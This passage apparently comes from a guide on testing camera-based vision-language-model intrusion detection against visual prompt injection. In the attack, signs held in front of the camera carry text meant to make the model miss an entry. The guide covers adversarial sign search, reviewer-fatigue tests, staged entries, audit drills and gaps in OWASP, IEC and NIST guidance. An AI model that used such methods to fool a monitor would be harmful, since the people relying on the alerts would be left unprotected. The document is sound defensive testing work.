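OWASP tells testers to assume that attackers know the attacks in the test set. It recommends that testers search for inputs that mislead the model for as long as a realistic attacker would, and practice on a similar model if the attacker couldn't reach the real one. The dock's testers should therefore receive the operator's prompt, a description of the text filter and the positions of the sensors. Testing only ready-made wording could make the system look far safer than it is, as the tool-call attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 showed.

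The search can start on a computer. Li and colleagues tried candidate texts on digital pictures with several likely questions and printed only the most effective ones. The dock's testers can do the same with stored clips from its camera.

Testers then have to measure the chosen sign on new entries. Suppose they try 20 signs ten times each, none of the signs has any effect, and the system misses 10 percent of entries anyway. There is a 77 percent chance that at least one sign will appear to cause three or more misses in ten. Reporting that sign's score would exaggerate the danger. A sign that really works will also cause misses on the new entries.

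Testing should also include the people who review alerts. For AI agents that need human approval, OWASP recommends testing whether urgent wording, confusion or a long series of requests wears down the reviewer. An equivalent test at the dock would stage many false alarms in one night, with one staged entry among them.

### Staged events after installation

A test before installation can't detect later changes. The owner could stage an ordinary entry every week, sometimes with a sign, at a time the guard doesn't know. If an update has raised the missed-event rate to 50 percent, four weekly entries have a 94 percent chance of including at least one miss. If the rate has risen to only 10 percent, the chance is 34 percent. Weekly entries are therefore good for detecting a serious failure, but finding a small decline takes a larger test.

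The owner should retest the system after any change to the model, prompt, text filter, frame rate or camera. Clips saved from the first test can be run through the new software, which costs little and needs no actors. Running a few of them every night may also reveal an unannounced change to a provider's model. But saved clips can't test a new lens or camera position, so after those changes the owner needs to stage new entries at the dock.

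The i-LIDS organizers gave manufacturers two sets of footage for development and kept a third private for the official evaluation. The dock's auditor should likewise withhold some signs and clips from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the product to pass that test.

After each staged entry, the owner should note in the log that it was a test. Otherwise the weekly report may count it as a burglary.

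### Rebuilding an incident

An alert test doesn't establish whether anyone could work out what happened afterwards. A drill can:

1. A colleague stages an entry with a sign, writes down the exact times and actions, and seals the account. On a second night, nothing happens.
2. Several weeks later, an auditor who wasn't there receives access to the footage and log, and has to find out whether anyone came in on either night.
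3. The auditor checks the log against the copy of its hash that the insurer holds, then identifies the frames the VLM received, its answer, and the reason the guard did or did not get an alert.
4. The auditor gives the model the same frames with the sign visible and with it masked.
5. The colleague opens the sealed account, and the two compare it with the auditor's findings.

The drill should take place shortly before the footage is due for deletion, when it is most likely to reveal missing files. The useful results are the errors in the reconstruction, the hours it took and any question the auditor couldn't answer. In a harder version, the colleague removes an entry from a copy of the log without telling the auditor.

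NPSA, the UK's protective security authority, has a scheme for assessing the cybersecurity of physical security products. Its questions include whether a product logs incidents with accurate timestamps and protects those logs in backups. The drill checks whether the installed system does both.

### What official guidance covers

The most relevant standard for video analytics is IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026). Part 6, published in February 2026, sets out how to test and grade software that analyzes live or recorded surveillance video. It covers events such as intrusion, line crossing and loitering, and grades the difficulty of conditions such as night, camera shake and partly hidden targets. SIST's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), the Slovenian edition, gives April 30, 2027 as the deadline for national adoption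 in Europe.

The IEC standard's scope and table of contents don't mention deceptive text or adversarial patterns. The closest listed condition is obscuration, which corresponds to the blank sign rather than the test text. A good grade is therefore useful evidence about ordinary performance, but not evidence that the product resists attacks that use signs.

Guidance on AI security has the opposite gap, covering prompt injection but giving little detail on testing it through cameras. OWASP's *Threats through use* says that an attacker can change the real world to influence a camera image, and OWASP tells testers to consider lighting when judging which attacks are feasible. It also advises them to test harmless inputs and report success rates instead of a single pass or fail. But its examples of indirect injection are a PDF and a support ticket, and its procedure for prompt injection doesn't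 specify a number of trials or include a blank-sign control. OWASP's separate *AI Testing Guide* lists 32 tests, including ones for indirect prompt injection and evasion, but none mentions images or cameras in its title.

Government programs offer only partial help. NIST's *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024) scores software on detecting whole activities in video. A detection counts as correct only if it names the right activity and overlaps enough in time with the real one. The software processes all the footage before it returns its detections, so the evaluation doesn't measure how soon a live alert would arrive. The UK has shut down the i-LIDS program, and according to BRE Group's *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme*, consultation on a replacement was to last until April 2025. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* found the agency's guide to perimeter alarms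 technically out of date and unsuited to testing new technologies. The agency has also published a draft guide for comment, *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems*.

None of these documents appears to set out a test with deceptive signs in front of an installed camera. A buyer who wants such a test has to write it into the purchase contract, including the four versions of the entry, the number of trials and the highest acceptable missed-event rate.
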